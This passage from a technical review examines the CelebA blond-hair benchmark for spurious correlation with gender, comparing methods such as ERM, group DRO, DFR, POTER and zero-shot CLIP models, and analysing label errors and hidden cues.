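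When attribute labels are unavailable, the paper instead uses the gap between the highest and lowest single-image loss in each class. This gap is never smaller than the gap between groups, but it can be too large to be useful. If the loss is error rate, the gap reaches 100 points whenever each class has at least one correct and one incorrect prediction.

### A larger shift is not a harder task

Ye and colleagues warn that the size of a shift doesn't indicate how difficult generalisation will be, and their results support this. Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, both have a diversity shift close to 1, but ERM reached 94.7% on Camelyon17 and 42.6% on Terra Incognita. Part of the difference comes from the number of classes, which the formulas also leave out. Terra Incognita has ten classes and Camelyon17 has two.

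Seo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in Colored MNIST by making colour the target instead of the digit. The correlation shift stayed the same, but the task became far easier. D_cor depends only on how often features and labels occur together, not on how easy either is to learn.

The effect of a shift also depends on the number of training images. In a Colored MNIST experiment, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared ERM with a model given grey digits, which couldn't use colour. With 500 training images, ERM scored 69% on the shifted test set and the grey model 82%. With 2,000 images and the same shift, the scores were 90% and 93%. The paper also argues that a strong shift in a simple feature, as in CelebA or Waterbirds, suits methods that use group labels, whereas subtle shifts spread over many features can be harder to remove. The spurious correlation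 may therefore be easier to remove in a benchmark with a large D_cor.

The size of a shift can also fail to match the loss of performance when researchers set that size directly. *INCONVENIENT* (2026), a benchmark of tabular data, strengthens or weakens the influence of a chosen feature. Weakening the influence less did not consistently reduce the loss of performance, probably because changing one feature's influence also changes that of others. *Rethinking GA2Ms* avoids this mismatch by using the drop in a model's performance as a proxy for the shift, because the distributions could not be inferred directly. A large shift then means a large drop in performance by definition, but its size depends on the model, and the measure cannot help explain why the model failed.

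## Training and scoring models on the benchmark

### Why ordinary training uses the cue

ERM uses gender because gender lowers the average loss. The usual loss is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Knowing a person's gender reduces uncertainty from 0.61 bits to 0.52, and this lowers the average log loss by the same amount. Using gender raises the loss on each image of a blond man from 2.7 bits to 5.6, but these images are so rare that this adds only 0.02 bits to the average. The lower loss on blond women and non-blond men outweighs that increase.

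A network that has learned to recognise blond hair gains much less from gender, so the order of learning matters. Networks tend to learn simple, prominent features first. Holstege and colleagues trace this preference to the last layer, which is a linear classifier applied to the network's internal features. When such a classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent moves it towards the max-margin solution, the smallest weight vector w that gets every example right by a fixed margin:

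minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ · (w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

Here xᵢ is the feature vector of image i and yᵢ is +1 or −1. The squared length can also be written as

‖w‖² = Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

where λₖ is the variance of the features along direction k and vₖ is the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling every direction to the same variance. A direction with nine times the variance therefore costs a ninth as much to use. If the visible signs of gender vary more across the network's features than the signs of hair colour do, gender is the cheaper cue.

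Predicting hair color from gender misclassifies blond men, so the classifier has to use other features to fit them. Holstege and colleagues' artificial training data, described earlier, also contain many noise features. With enough of these, the classifier used them to fit the exceptions and used the spurious feature for everything else. A network that does this on CelebA can classify every blond man in the training set correctly and still fail on new ones. Whitening, which rescales the features so that all directions have equal variance, removes the classifier's preference for high-variance cues. It raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA without group labels, which supports the explanation.

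If a model learns the cue first, its early mistakes should be mostly on images that break the correlation. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive how strong this effect is. Let ρ be the share of training images on which the cue matches the label, and ε the share on which the early model's prediction departs from the cue. Then

P(cue and label differ | error) = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

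With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, values that suit Waterbirds, 72% of the errors are on images that break the correlation, although these make up only 5% of the data. The natural CelebA split fits the assumption badly, because a model that followed gender would classify every woman as blond. Errors on CelebA are still informative, but less so. Garg and colleagues' method, neural classification trees (NCT), sends misclassified images to a "hard" branch. The hard branch for blond hair receives 73% of blond men and may receive up to a quarter of blond women. Since CelebA has about 16 times as many blond women as blond men, men could be as few as 15% of the blond images in that branch.

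### Giving rare groups more weight

Group reweighting changes the average that training minimises. It weights each image by the inverse of its group's size, so that the four groups count equally:

θ_RW = arg min over θ of ¼ · Σ_g (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where n_g is the number of training images in group g. Group DRO replaces the average over groups with a maximum:

θ_DRO = arg min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

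Group DRO keeps a weight for each group. After each batch, it multiplies each weight by exp(η · the group's loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then updates the network on the weighted loss. The weights therefore depend on the model's loss on each group, unlike in group reweighting, where they depend only on group size.

Memorisation limits both methods. If a network has almost no loss on any training image, every weighted average of the losses is close to zero, and so is the worst group's loss, so changing the weights has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO helped large networks only with strong regularisation or early stopping, which keep the network from fitting the training set perfectly.

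*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* describes POTER, a newer method that gives each image its own weight. POTER builds a reference set from validation images with group labels, mainly from the groups that break the correlation. It then uses optimal transport to find the closest overall match between the training and reference images within each class, and gives more weight to training images that lie close to the reference set. The table compares the average weight per CelebA training image under four schemes, where 1 is the weight under ERM. The last row gives the odds ratio of the weighted data.

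| | ERM | Class weighting | Group reweighting | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 1 | 3.4 | 29.3 | 12.7 |
| Blond women | 1 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Non-blond women | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Non-blond men | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Odds ratio | 15.4 | 15.4 | 1 | 1.1 |

POTER gives blond men less than half the weight that group reweighting does, yet it removes almost all of the association between blond hair and gender. It can do this because it also weights non-blond women more than two and a half times as heavily as non-blond men.

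### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that an ERM network has already learned features for recognising hair colour but that its last layer uses them poorly. The method has three steps.

1. Train the whole network with ERM, then freeze everything except the last layer. The frozen part turns an image x into features φ(x).
2. Draw equal numbers of images from each group, usually from the validation split.
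3. Fit a new last layer on them, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero: arg min over w and b of Σⱼ ℓ(w·φ(xⱼ) + b, yⱼ) + λ‖w‖₁.

CelebA's validation split has 182 blond men, so the balanced set has 728 images. The full procedure averages the results of several draws. *SAGE* lists a worst-group accuracy of 88.3% for full DFR, but its own experiment with a single draw and no penalty reached 62.8%.

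The same paper contains good evidence for the assumption behind DFR. Refitting only the last layer of an ERM network on 752 generated face images raised its worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 79.5%, so the frozen features must already have carried enough information about hair colour. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern across several datasets dominated by spurious correlation. Balancing the data for the last layer alone improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 relative to ERM, while balancing it for the rest of the network made almost no difference (−0.3).

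Features can still be improved. The SAGE researchers added generated images of rare kinds of people to the training set and fitted the last layer on the official validation images as before, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose by 18.5 points.

### Scores on the natural split

In papers from 2026, models trained with ERM still score far lower on their worst group than on average. *SAGE* reports 44.6% on the worst group and 95.5% on average for a ResNet-50, a standard image network. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* lists 47.7% and 94.9%, and Garg and colleagues list 40.3% and 95.7%. The worst-group scores differ by up to seven points, or about 13 photographs of blond men.

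The next table sorts methods by the group labels they need. The scores for group DRO, PDE, LEIA and POTER come from the optimal transport paper, those for GEORGE, ExMap and NCT come from Garg and colleagues, and the rest come from *SAGE*.

| Group labels used | Method | Main idea | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | Group DRO | Minimise the worst group's loss | 89.3% | 92.6% |
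| Training and validation | PDE | Start from balanced data, then add the rest | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Validation, for fitting | DFR | Refit the last layer | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Validation, for fitting | POTER | Weight images by closeness to a reference set | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| Validation | LEIA | Make a low-rank adjustment to a trained model | 85.0% | 95.2% |
| Validation, for selection | JTT | Train again with more weight on earlier errors | 81.1% | 88.0% |
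| None | JTT | As above | 40.6% | |
| None | ERM | Minimise average loss | 44.6% | 95.5% |
| None | GEORGE | Cluster the features of an ERM model into groups | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| None | MaskTune | Hide the regions the model relied on, then retrain | 78.0% | 91.3% |
| None | ExMap | Cluster maps of the regions the model relied on | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| None | SAGE | Generate images of rare kinds | 85.7% | 90.1% |
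| None | NCT | Send misclassified images to separate branches | 86.1% | 88.4% |

Most of these numbers come from earlier papers. *SAGE* ran only ERM and its own method, so the rows differ in tuning and preprocessing as well as in method. Small gaps mean little. NCT's lead over SAGE is smaller than the gain from classifying one more photograph of a blond man correctly. *SAGE* reports a lead of 7.7 points over MaskTune, the best earlier method without group labels in its comparison. Including ExMap would cut that lead to 1.3 points.

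The best methods without group labels now come within about five points of the best methods with them, but some rely on models pretrained on other data. SAGE finds rare kinds of image by clustering CLIP features, and generates new ones with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Both models learned from enormous collections of captioned images, in which gender is a common topic. SAGE therefore uses knowledge about gender that a model trained from scratch on CelebA without gender labels would not have.

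Methods that raise worst-group accuracy usually lower average accuracy. On the official test split, SAGE correctly classifies at least 74 more blond men than ERM but makes roughly 1,080 more errors overall. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the classifier is for. The loss in average accuracy also varies by method. LEIA almost matches ERM's average accuracy while reaching 85.0% on the worst group.

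Errors in the training labels can undo much of the progress in worst-group accuracy. In the optimal transport paper, randomly flipping 10% of CelebA's training labels cut group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 89.3% to 66.9%, but POTER's only from 90.4% to 87.6%. Group DRO probably suffers because the flips mislabel about 6,690 non-blond men as blond and leave only about 1,250 blond men correctly labelled. If the groups are defined by the flipped labels, about five-sixths of the blond male group, which needs the most attention, is mislabelled. POTER is less affected because it compares images with a clean reference set, and a dark-haired man labelled blond lies far from the blond men in that set.

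### How validation data changes the ranking

The two JTT results in the table differ by 40 points, depending on whether the validation set has group labels. With these labels, researchers can choose the settings that give the best worst-group accuracy, including how long to train before collecting errors and how much extra weight to give them. JTT does worse than ERM without the labels.

Yang and colleagues studied this dependence by comparing 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models in total. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best one with three random seeds. In their hardest condition, neither the training set nor the validation set has group labels. Methods that need groups then use the classes instead, so group DRO minimizes the loss on the worse of the two hair classes. The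 researchers choose settings by worst-class accuracy, the lower of the accuracies on blond and non-blond images. The table sets their CelebA results beside *SAGE*'s figures for the same methods with group labels. LfF (learning from failure) trains one network to be biased, then trains a second with more weight on the images that are hard for the first.

| Method | Worst group, with group labels | Worst group, no group labels |
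|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| DFR | 88.3% | 73.7% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 48.3% |
| LfF | 77.2% | 53.0% |
| Class resampling | | 74.1% |
| ERM | | 57.6% |

Without group labels, plain class resampling scores highest. It shows the network equal numbers of blond and non-blond images. The order of JTT and LfF is reversed, and both score below ERM. ERM scores higher here than in the 2026 papers, plausibly because Yang and colleagues chose its settings by worst-class accuracy.

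In a separate comparison, they measured how much worst-group test accuracy each selection rule loses relative to an oracle that picks the stopping point where that accuracy is highest. On CelebA, stopping at the highest overall accuracy lost 18.6 points on average across methods, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lost 5.0. Over six datasets, the losses averaged 15.0 and 1.8 points. They call the worst-class rule surprisingly effective. It clearly beats overall accuracy, but on CelebA it did no better than balanced accuracy (the mean of the two class accuracies), which lost 4.4 points.

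The worst-class rule works because blond men are 6.8% of blond test images but only 0.9% of all test images, so errors on them lower blond-class accuracy more than overall accuracy. But most of that class is still blond women, so the rule can still miss poor accuracy on blond men. Suppose one model correctly classifies 91% of blond women and 62% of blond men, while another correctly classifies 88% of each. If both are more accurate on non-blond images, worst-class accuracy is 89% for the first model and 88% for the second. The rule therefore selects the first model, even though it misclassifies far more blond men.

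Yang and colleagues also warn against relying on worst-group accuracy alone. Across their models, it was negatively correlated with worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. In CelebA, for example, a classifier that got 90% of every group right would score well on worst-group accuracy. But it would label about 4,120 people in the official test split blond, only 58% of them correctly. Only 18% of the men it labelled blond would be blond, because a 10% error rate on 7,535 non-blond men produces far more false positives than there are blond men in the split.

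### Older scores of 87%

Several years earlier, Ye and colleagues ran sixteen algorithms on the subsampled CelebA environments of *OoD-Bench*. ERM scored 87.2%. Group DRO and Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, tied for the best score at 87.5%. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment. On Colored MNIST it scored 60.2%, double ERM's 29.9%, but on CelebA it scored 85.4%, below ERM. At the time, it was natural to conclude that specialised methods barely help on realistic images.

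ERM's 87.2% and the 44.6% in *SAGE* measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that subsampling made the task easy or that ERM has got worse.

| | *SAGE* | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Lowest of four group accuracies | Average over four equal groups |
| Training images | 162,770, of which 15% blond | About 43,700, half of them blond |
| Blond men in training | 1,387 | About 1,250 |
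| Choice of settings | Taken from Sagawa and colleagues | Best accuracy on images distributed like the test set |
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |

Most of the gap comes from the choice of score. Seo and colleagues' ordinary classifier for blond hair had a worst-group accuracy of 41.0% and a group-balanced accuracy of 80.4%, a difference of 39 points for the same model. An average of 87.2% over four equal groups could include a group at 48.8% if the other three were at 100%. Balanced classes also contribute, since a model trained on half blond images is less biased toward answering "not blond" on ambiguous images.

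Selecting models on images from the balanced test distribution, where gender has no predictive value, probably contributes too. Ye and colleagues tried 20 random settings per algorithm and kept the best. They argue that validation images from the training environments are unsuitable because very high accuracy there often goes with heavy reliance on the cue. The argument is fair, but selecting on balanced images gives ERM information about the test set that it does not normally get, which makes it a harder baseline to beat.

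Group DRO also differs between the two settings. Ye and colleagues adapted their code from the benchmark suite DomainBed, in which the groups are the training environments rather than combinations of hair colour and gender. Reweighting the two training environments cannot bring phi below 0.85, its value in the environment with the weaker association, so this version of group DRO could not have removed the association. Its tie with ERM is weak evidence about the version that treats blond men as a separate group.

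### Vision-language models without CelebA training

A vision-language model such as CLIP can classify hair colour without any training on CelebA. It converts images and text into vectors in a shared space, and the classifier picks the class whose description lies closest to the image:

f(x) = arg max over c of sim(φ_I(x), φ_T(t_c))

where φ_I and φ_T are the image and text encoders, t_c is a description of class c, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This is called zero-shot classification. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models this way in July 2026. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters and came from 16 families, with 24 training datasets among them. For CelebA, the prompts described a person with blonde, golden or platinum blonde hair, for example,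 or with black, brown, red or grey hair.

The best model reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, about the same as group DRO with full group labels. This was the highest score among 194 models tested on the same images, so it is probably partly due to luck, but several other models scored above 87%.

Larger models did better overall. The rank correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA but only 0.05 on UrbanCars, a benchmark with two spurious cues at once. The correlation between parameter count and ImageNet accuracy was 0.68. But larger models are often trained on more data as well. To separate the effects of size and data, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of models that differed only in size and compared every pair within each set. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA, its worst-group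 accuracy was lower in 16 of the 26 comparisons, and 0.56 points lower on average across all of them.

The evidence supports the claim that scaling makes no consistent difference to robustness on CelebA, but not their stronger conclusion that it hurts more often than it helps. A split of 16 to 10 could easily arise by chance, the comparisons overlap because they reuse the same 29 models, and a half-point difference amounts to about one photograph of a blond man. Every set also starts with a model that scores at least 83%, so the comparisons provide little evidence about scaling from a small model to a medium-sized one.

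Training data looks more important. Training set size had a rank correlation of 0.57 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. Filtering seems to matter too. Models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered set of about a billion image-text pairs, averaged 81.1% on CelebA's worst group, against 52.7% for models trained on an unfiltered pool of the same size. But the filtered data also raised ImageNet accuracy from 54.0% to 77.3%, so much of the gain on CelebA may come from better image recognition in general rather than less reliance on gender.

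Unlike ERM models, zero-shot models never trained on CelebA's labels, so any link they make between blond hair and women comes from images and captions on the web. A zero-shot model can also score low because it separates blond from light brown hair differently than CelebA's annotators did, even if it ignores gender completely.

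## Checking the labels and looking for hidden cues

Accuracy on blond men measures how often a classifier agrees with CelebA's labels. If some of the 180 test images in that group show women, or men with light brown hair, correct predictions can be counted as errors. Even if the labels were perfect, blond hair might occur together with visible features that CelebA does not label, and a model could still rely on one of these hidden cues after a designer has balanced hair colour against gender.

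### How consistently people apply the labels

For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, two annotators independently labelled 1,000 random CelebA images for all 40 attributes, looking only at the cropped faces. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of images that are the same photograph apart from edits such as a change in brightness, and counted how often the labels differed within a pair. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (Liu and Guo, 2018) compared labels across each person's images. Terhörst and colleagues' three evaluators checked CelebA's labels as well as those in MAAD-Face, again with 50 positive and 50 negative images per attribute.

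| | Male | Blond_Hair | Wavy_Hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new annotators disagree | 2.3% | 10.1% | 29.9% |
| Copies of one photograph have different labels | 0.2% | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Label differs from the person's most common label | 0.6% | 6.8% | 17.5% |
| Three evaluators disagree with CelebA | 0% | 6% | 18% |

The percentages in the third row are half the index that Liu and Guo publish. By every measure, Male is the most reliable of these labels and Wavy_Hair the least. People restyle and dye their hair, so the third row overstates the errors for the two hair attributes.

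The 10.1% disagreement rate for Blond_Hair understates how unreliable the blond labels are, because most images are clearly not blond. If each annotator labeled about 150 of the 1,000 images blond, which is the rate in CelebA's labels, then both chose blond for only about 100 images and disagreed on another 101.

The same researchers then estimated separate error rates for positive and negative labels, but only for the 12 attributes with at least 95% agreement, which include Male but not Blond_Hair. For each attribute, two people labelled at least 500 images that CelebA marks as positive and at least 500 that it marks as negative, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They judged that 21 of the 500 images CelebA marks as male showed women (4.2%), and that 1 of the 563 it marks as not male showed a man (0.18%).

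The 4.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the table. It would mean that about 1.8% of all CelebA images show women labelled male, three times the share of Male labels that conflict with the person's usual label. The original annotators may have labelled some women as male in every photograph, or the auditors may have misjudged some of the tightly cropped faces. The evaluators in the table's last row found no errors among 50 images labelled male, but that would happen about 12% of the time even if the true rate were 4.2%.

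For Blond_Hair, the evaluators' results do allow separate rejection rates for positive and negative labels. They rejected 3 of the 50 positive labels and 3 of the 50 negative ones, so both rates are 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 17%. Because the training split has many more non-blond images, 6% is about 8,300 non-blond images and about 1,460 blond ones.

Auditors also disagree with each other. In the larger audit, 57% of positive Goatee labels and 17% of positive Gray_Hair labels were wrong. Terhörst and colleagues' evaluators put the same rates at 6% and 2%. Sampling error cannot explain gaps of that size, so the two teams probably defined the attributes differently. An "error rate" for a CelebA attribute therefore partly measures how much the auditor's definition differs from the original annotators' undocumented one.

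### What label errors do to a small group

A low rate of labelling errors in a large group can produce a large share of the images in a small one. The official test split has 2,480 images labelled as blond women and 180 labelled as blond men. If annotators had labelled 1% of blond women as male, about 25 of the 180 images (14%) would show women. The split also has 7,535 images of non-blond men. If 1% of those had been labelled blond, they would account for about 75 of the 180 (42%). Errors in the other direction have little effect, since mislabelling 1% of the blond men would remove about two images.

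The audit's 4.2% gives an even larger figure. If that share of the 7,715 test images labelled male showed women, there would be 324 such images. If a fifth of those women were blond, like women in the test split generally, 66 of the 180 images labelled as blond men would show women. The true number is probably much lower, because women whom annotators mistake for men are likely to have short hair and may be blond less often. If they were blond only as often as the men, the number would be about 8.

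Blond women mislabeled as men raise a biased classifier's score on the blond-male group. A classifier that gets 41% of blond men and 95% of blond women right would score 49% on a group of 155 men and 25 women. Non-blond men mislabeled as blond lower the score of any good classifier. If 75 of the 180 images showed such men, a classifier that judged all hair correctly would score only 58%.

Published scores limit how many of the 180 men labelled blond in the test split could be mislabelled. A classifier trained with Group DRO, which never saw these images in training, classifies 89% of them as blond. If the labelling errors were random, a good classifier would reject most of the non-blond men, so there can hardly be more than about 20 of them.

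This argument does not rule out errors that follow a pattern, because a classifier can learn the pattern. For example, the larger audit corrected the Mouth_Slightly_Open labels throughout CelebA, partly by hand and partly with classifiers, and the share of positive labels rose from 48% to 63%. Four networks trained on the original labels scored about 94% against the original test labels, but only 85% to 86% against the corrected ones. If CelebA's annotators called light brown hair blond under some conditions, a Blond_Hair classifier could also score well by learning that pattern.

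Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, describe a way to find wrong labels without reviewing every image. They train a classifier on part of the data and apply it to the rest, in rotation. With b as the label (1 or 0) and p as the predicted probability of a positive label, each label gets the score

s = b · p + (1 − b) · (1 − p)

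A low score means that the label is implausible according to the classifier. Each image's overall score is a weighted average of its label scores, dominated by the lowest. The check covered a few CelebA attributes, including No_Beard, Eyeglasses and Smiling, but not Blond_Hair or Male. Human reviewers found wrong labels on 15 of 100 random images and on 67 of the 100 most suspicious ones.

The method is risky for an attribute-pair benchmark. An ordinary classifier for blond hair misclassifies more than half of the blond men, so it would give their labels low scores even when those labels are correct. Automatically deleting every suspicious image would remove much of the minority group and strengthen the correlation. The test set has only 180 images of blond men, so it is safer to have two people check them all.

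### Label errors that create or hide a correlation

Label errors also change the association that the benchmark depends on. Let π be the true share of blond people of one gender, t the chance that an annotator labels a blond person blond, and f the chance that an annotator labels a non-blond person blond. The share labelled blond is then

t · π + f · (1 − π)

The table uses invented rates to show two cases. In the first, the annotators make the same errors for women and men. In the second, their errors depend on gender.

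| | t and f, women | t and f, men | True blond share, women and men | Labelled blond, women and men | Odds ratio, true and labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors | 90%, 1% | 90%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 23.3%, 1.9% | 33 and 15.7 |
| Correlation hidden | 80%, 1% | 95%, 6% | 20%, 12% | 16.8%, 16.7% | 1.8 and 1.0 |

Errors that do not depend on gender can only weaken an association, as long as annotators do better than chance. They can weaken it a great deal when one group is rare. In the first row, labelling 1% of non-blond people as blond cuts the odds ratio by about half, and more than half of the men labelled blond are then not blond.

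Errors that depend on gender can create a correlation, as in the earlier example of borderline blond hair, but they can also hide one. In the second row, blond hair is more common among women, yet the labels show almost the same share for women and men. Errors in Male that depend on hair can also distort the association. If annotators labelled half of the blond men as women, the odds ratio would at least double. Checks that report one overall error rate per attribute cannot detect these distortions. An auditor would have to measure t and f in each group, but blond men make up less than 1% of a random sample.

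### The Attention-IoU experiment

Relabelling helps only with features that someone has thought to label. *Attention IoU* looked for evidence of an unlabelled feature in the parts of the image that a network uses. It used GradCAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that most influence a network's answer. GradCAM takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each by how strongly the answer responds to it, and adds them up.

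Their score compares two such maps. After dividing each map by its total, so that its cells sum to one, they calculate

score(M₁, M₂) = Σ M₁ · M₂ / Σ ((M₁ + M₂)/2)²

with both sums over all cells. Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. The scale is not intuitive in between. If one map puts 70% of its weight on the hair and 30% on the face, and the other does the reverse, the score for those two regions is still 0.84.

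To compare an attribute with Male, they computed both maps for each image and averaged the scores. They used networks trained on a 30,000-image subset of CelebA that comes with outlines of the hair, eyes and other features. Blond_Hair scored 0.72 and Wavy_Hair 0.65, although the networks' predictions for the two attributes correlated about equally with their predictions for Male (0.34 and 0.37 in absolute value). The main difference was that the blond hair maps put more weight around the eyes and nose.

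The researchers tested whether the correlation in the training labels explains the overlap. They subsampled the training images so that the phi coefficient between each hair attribute and Male took values from −0.5 to −0.1. The sign is negative because Male is coded 1 for men. For each target value, an optimiser chose the four group sizes closest to the original ones without exceeding them. In a second run, the researchers gave all the training sets the same total size.

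They summarised the results with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of results in the same order on both measures minus the share in opposite orders. For Wavy_Hair, τ was 0.785, so the overlap with the Male map shrank as the correlation weakened. For Blond_Hair, τ was 0.007, and the overlap showed no significant trend. The researchers infer that an unlabelled confounder may link blond hair with gender. The network would then focus on the face because of some quality of the images that changing the label proportions does not remove.

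They also warn that methods which rebalance the groups might therefore struggle on Blond_Hair. But Group DRO and DFR, which use group labels to rebalance the training signal, both raise accuracy on blond men, the worst group, from under 50% to nearly 90%. A hidden confounder might still account for some of the remaining errors.

### Other explanations for the unchanged overlap

Noise in the Wavy_Hair labels could produce the same contrast without any confounder. The researchers considered noise as an explanation for the original gap between the two scores, but it could also affect the sweep. New annotators disagree about wavy hair three times as often as about blond hair. A network that cannot learn a clean rule from the hair is more likely to rely on gender when gender is informative, and less likely when it is not. Its maps would then follow the correlation more closely than those of a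 network with a clearer target.

The sweeps also changed more than the correlation. With CelebA's natural shares of blond people and women, phi cannot exceed 0.36 in absolute value for Blond_Hair, so reaching −0.5 requires changing at least one of those shares. For Wavy_Hair the limit is about 0.58, so the shares can stay the same. If the 30,000-image subset has similar shares, the Blond_Hair sweep had to change them and the Wavy_Hair sweep did not, and in the Blond_Hair sweep an effect of the changing shares could have cancelled an effect of the correlation.

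Neither sweep reached a phi of zero. At a phi of −0.1 and with natural shares, 18% of the women and 11% of the men would still be blond, so gender would still help predict hair color. Kendall's τ also detects only a steady rise or fall, so an overlap that fell and then rose could give a value near zero.

The most basic limitation of an attention map is that it shows which regions of an image a network attends to, but not what information it extracts from them. A network might attend to the area near the eyes to compare the hair with the eyebrows or skin, which would help it classify hair colour under unusual lighting. Its attention map would then overlap with the Male map even if the network used no gender cues.

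The researchers found a false alarm of this kind. Eyeglasses scored 0.86 against Male, far higher than expected from their weak correlation of 0.26. The researchers trained separate networks to recognise gender in people with and without glasses. For people with glasses, the networks relied mainly on the mouth, because the glasses hid the useful features around the eyes. The score was high because glasses and some signs of gender occupy the same part of the face.

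Another experiment suggests that attention maps separate hair from face especially poorly in CelebA. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) splits images into the region that an ERM network attends to most and the remainder, then combines parts from images of different classes to make new training examples. The experiment was run once assuming that the high-attention region contains the object that determines the label, and once assuming that the remainder does. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the validation data. Each Dominoes image combines a vehicle (the target) with a handwritten digit (the cue).

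| | High-attention region taken as the target | High-attention region taken as the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| Dominoes | 19.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 84.6% | 83.9% |

One assumption is clearly right on Waterbirds and Dominoes, but the choice of assumption makes almost no difference on CelebA. Noohdani and colleagues suggest that this is because the network's attention does not cover all of the hair, so both parts of the image contain some.

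### Visible companions of blond hair

If there is a hidden cue, the shape and amount of hair are obvious places to look. Noohdani and colleagues counted two attributes that correlate with hair colour and that CelebA labels.

| | Blond images | Non-blond images | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair | 46% | 29% | 2.1 |
| Bald or wearing a hat | 0.6% | 8.2% | 0.06 |

The paper's text gives the share of blond people who are bald or wear a hat as 0.05%, but its counts (166 out of 29,983) give 0.55%. The association between blond hair and being bald or wearing a hat has an odds ratio of 0.06, or about 1/16, so it is about as strong as the one with gender. But it is not spurious in the same way. A hat or a bald head often leaves no hair to judge, so a classifier that answers "not blond" is using relevant evidence.

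Gender probably explains most of the difference in waviness. If gender and wavy hair have a correlation of 0.37 in CelebA's labels, the value from the Attention-IoU networks, then about 47% of women and 12% of men in the dataset have wavy hair. Women appear in 94% of the blond images and 52% of the non-blond ones. If waviness depended only on gender, about 45% of the blond images and 30% of the non-blond images would show wavy hair, which is close to the actual percentages.

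Hair length is a better candidate. Noohdani and colleagues report that short hair occurs more often with non-blond hair, but they judged this by eye because CelebA has no label for length. They suggest that such differences in hair volume partly explain why their method did less well on CelebA than on other benchmarks. The method is designed for cues in a separate part of the image, such as the background, whereas length is a property of the hair itself.

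Whether balancing on gender removes a companion depends on how the companion varies within each gender. In a set with four equal groups, the remaining association between hair colour and a hidden cue h is

P(h|blond) − P(h|non-blond) = ½ · Σₐ [P(h|blond, a) − P(h|non-blond, a)]

where the sum is over women and men. A cue that depends only on gender, as waviness nearly does by the estimate above, drops out. Suppose instead that 80% of blond women have long hair, compared with 65% of non-blond women, 25% of blond men and 10% of non-blond men. In the natural data, long hair would then be 38 percentage points more common among blond people than among others. Balancing the four groups would cut that to 15 points, and a model could still use length to predict colour.

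Balancing on hair length as well would take eight groups. If 25% of the blond men had long hair, the test split would contain 45 images of them, enough for a standard error of about 6 points at 80% accuracy. Long-haired blond men are also the ones annotators are most likely to have mistaken for women.

It would take less work to label hair length only in the blond test images and score short-haired and long-haired people separately. If a classifier failed on short-haired blond women about as often as on short-haired blond men, its low score on blond men would have more to do with hair length than with gender.

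### Tests with synthetic faces

With photographs, a tester can rarely vary one feature while holding the others fixed. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a four-step procedure for generating matched faces. The procedure uses StyleGAN2, an image generator that turns a vector of numbers into a face.

1. Generate 5,000 random faces and have people rate each one for gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and smiling.
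2. For each attribute, find the direction in the vector space along which the ratings change, and adjust it so that moving along it leaves the other attributes as unchanged as possible.
3. From each of 1,000 starting points, generate eight faces that cover every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.
4. Have people rate the new faces, discard those that look fake or ambiguous, and use the ratings instead of the intended values as the truth.

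They applied the test to two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset designed to be more balanced. Gender was the target, whereas in the standard CelebA benchmark it is the cue. For comparison, they tested both classifiers on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains portraits of members of six national parliaments. On those portraits, both classifiers made most of their errors on dark-skinned women, as commercial systems had in an earlier study.

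Among synthetic faces with the same gender and hair length, by contrast, skin tone had no consistent effect on errors. Error rates were higher for women with short hair than for women with longer hair. Facial hair, makeup and age also had effects in a regression that adjusted for all the rated attributes, but the effect of skin tone was negligible.

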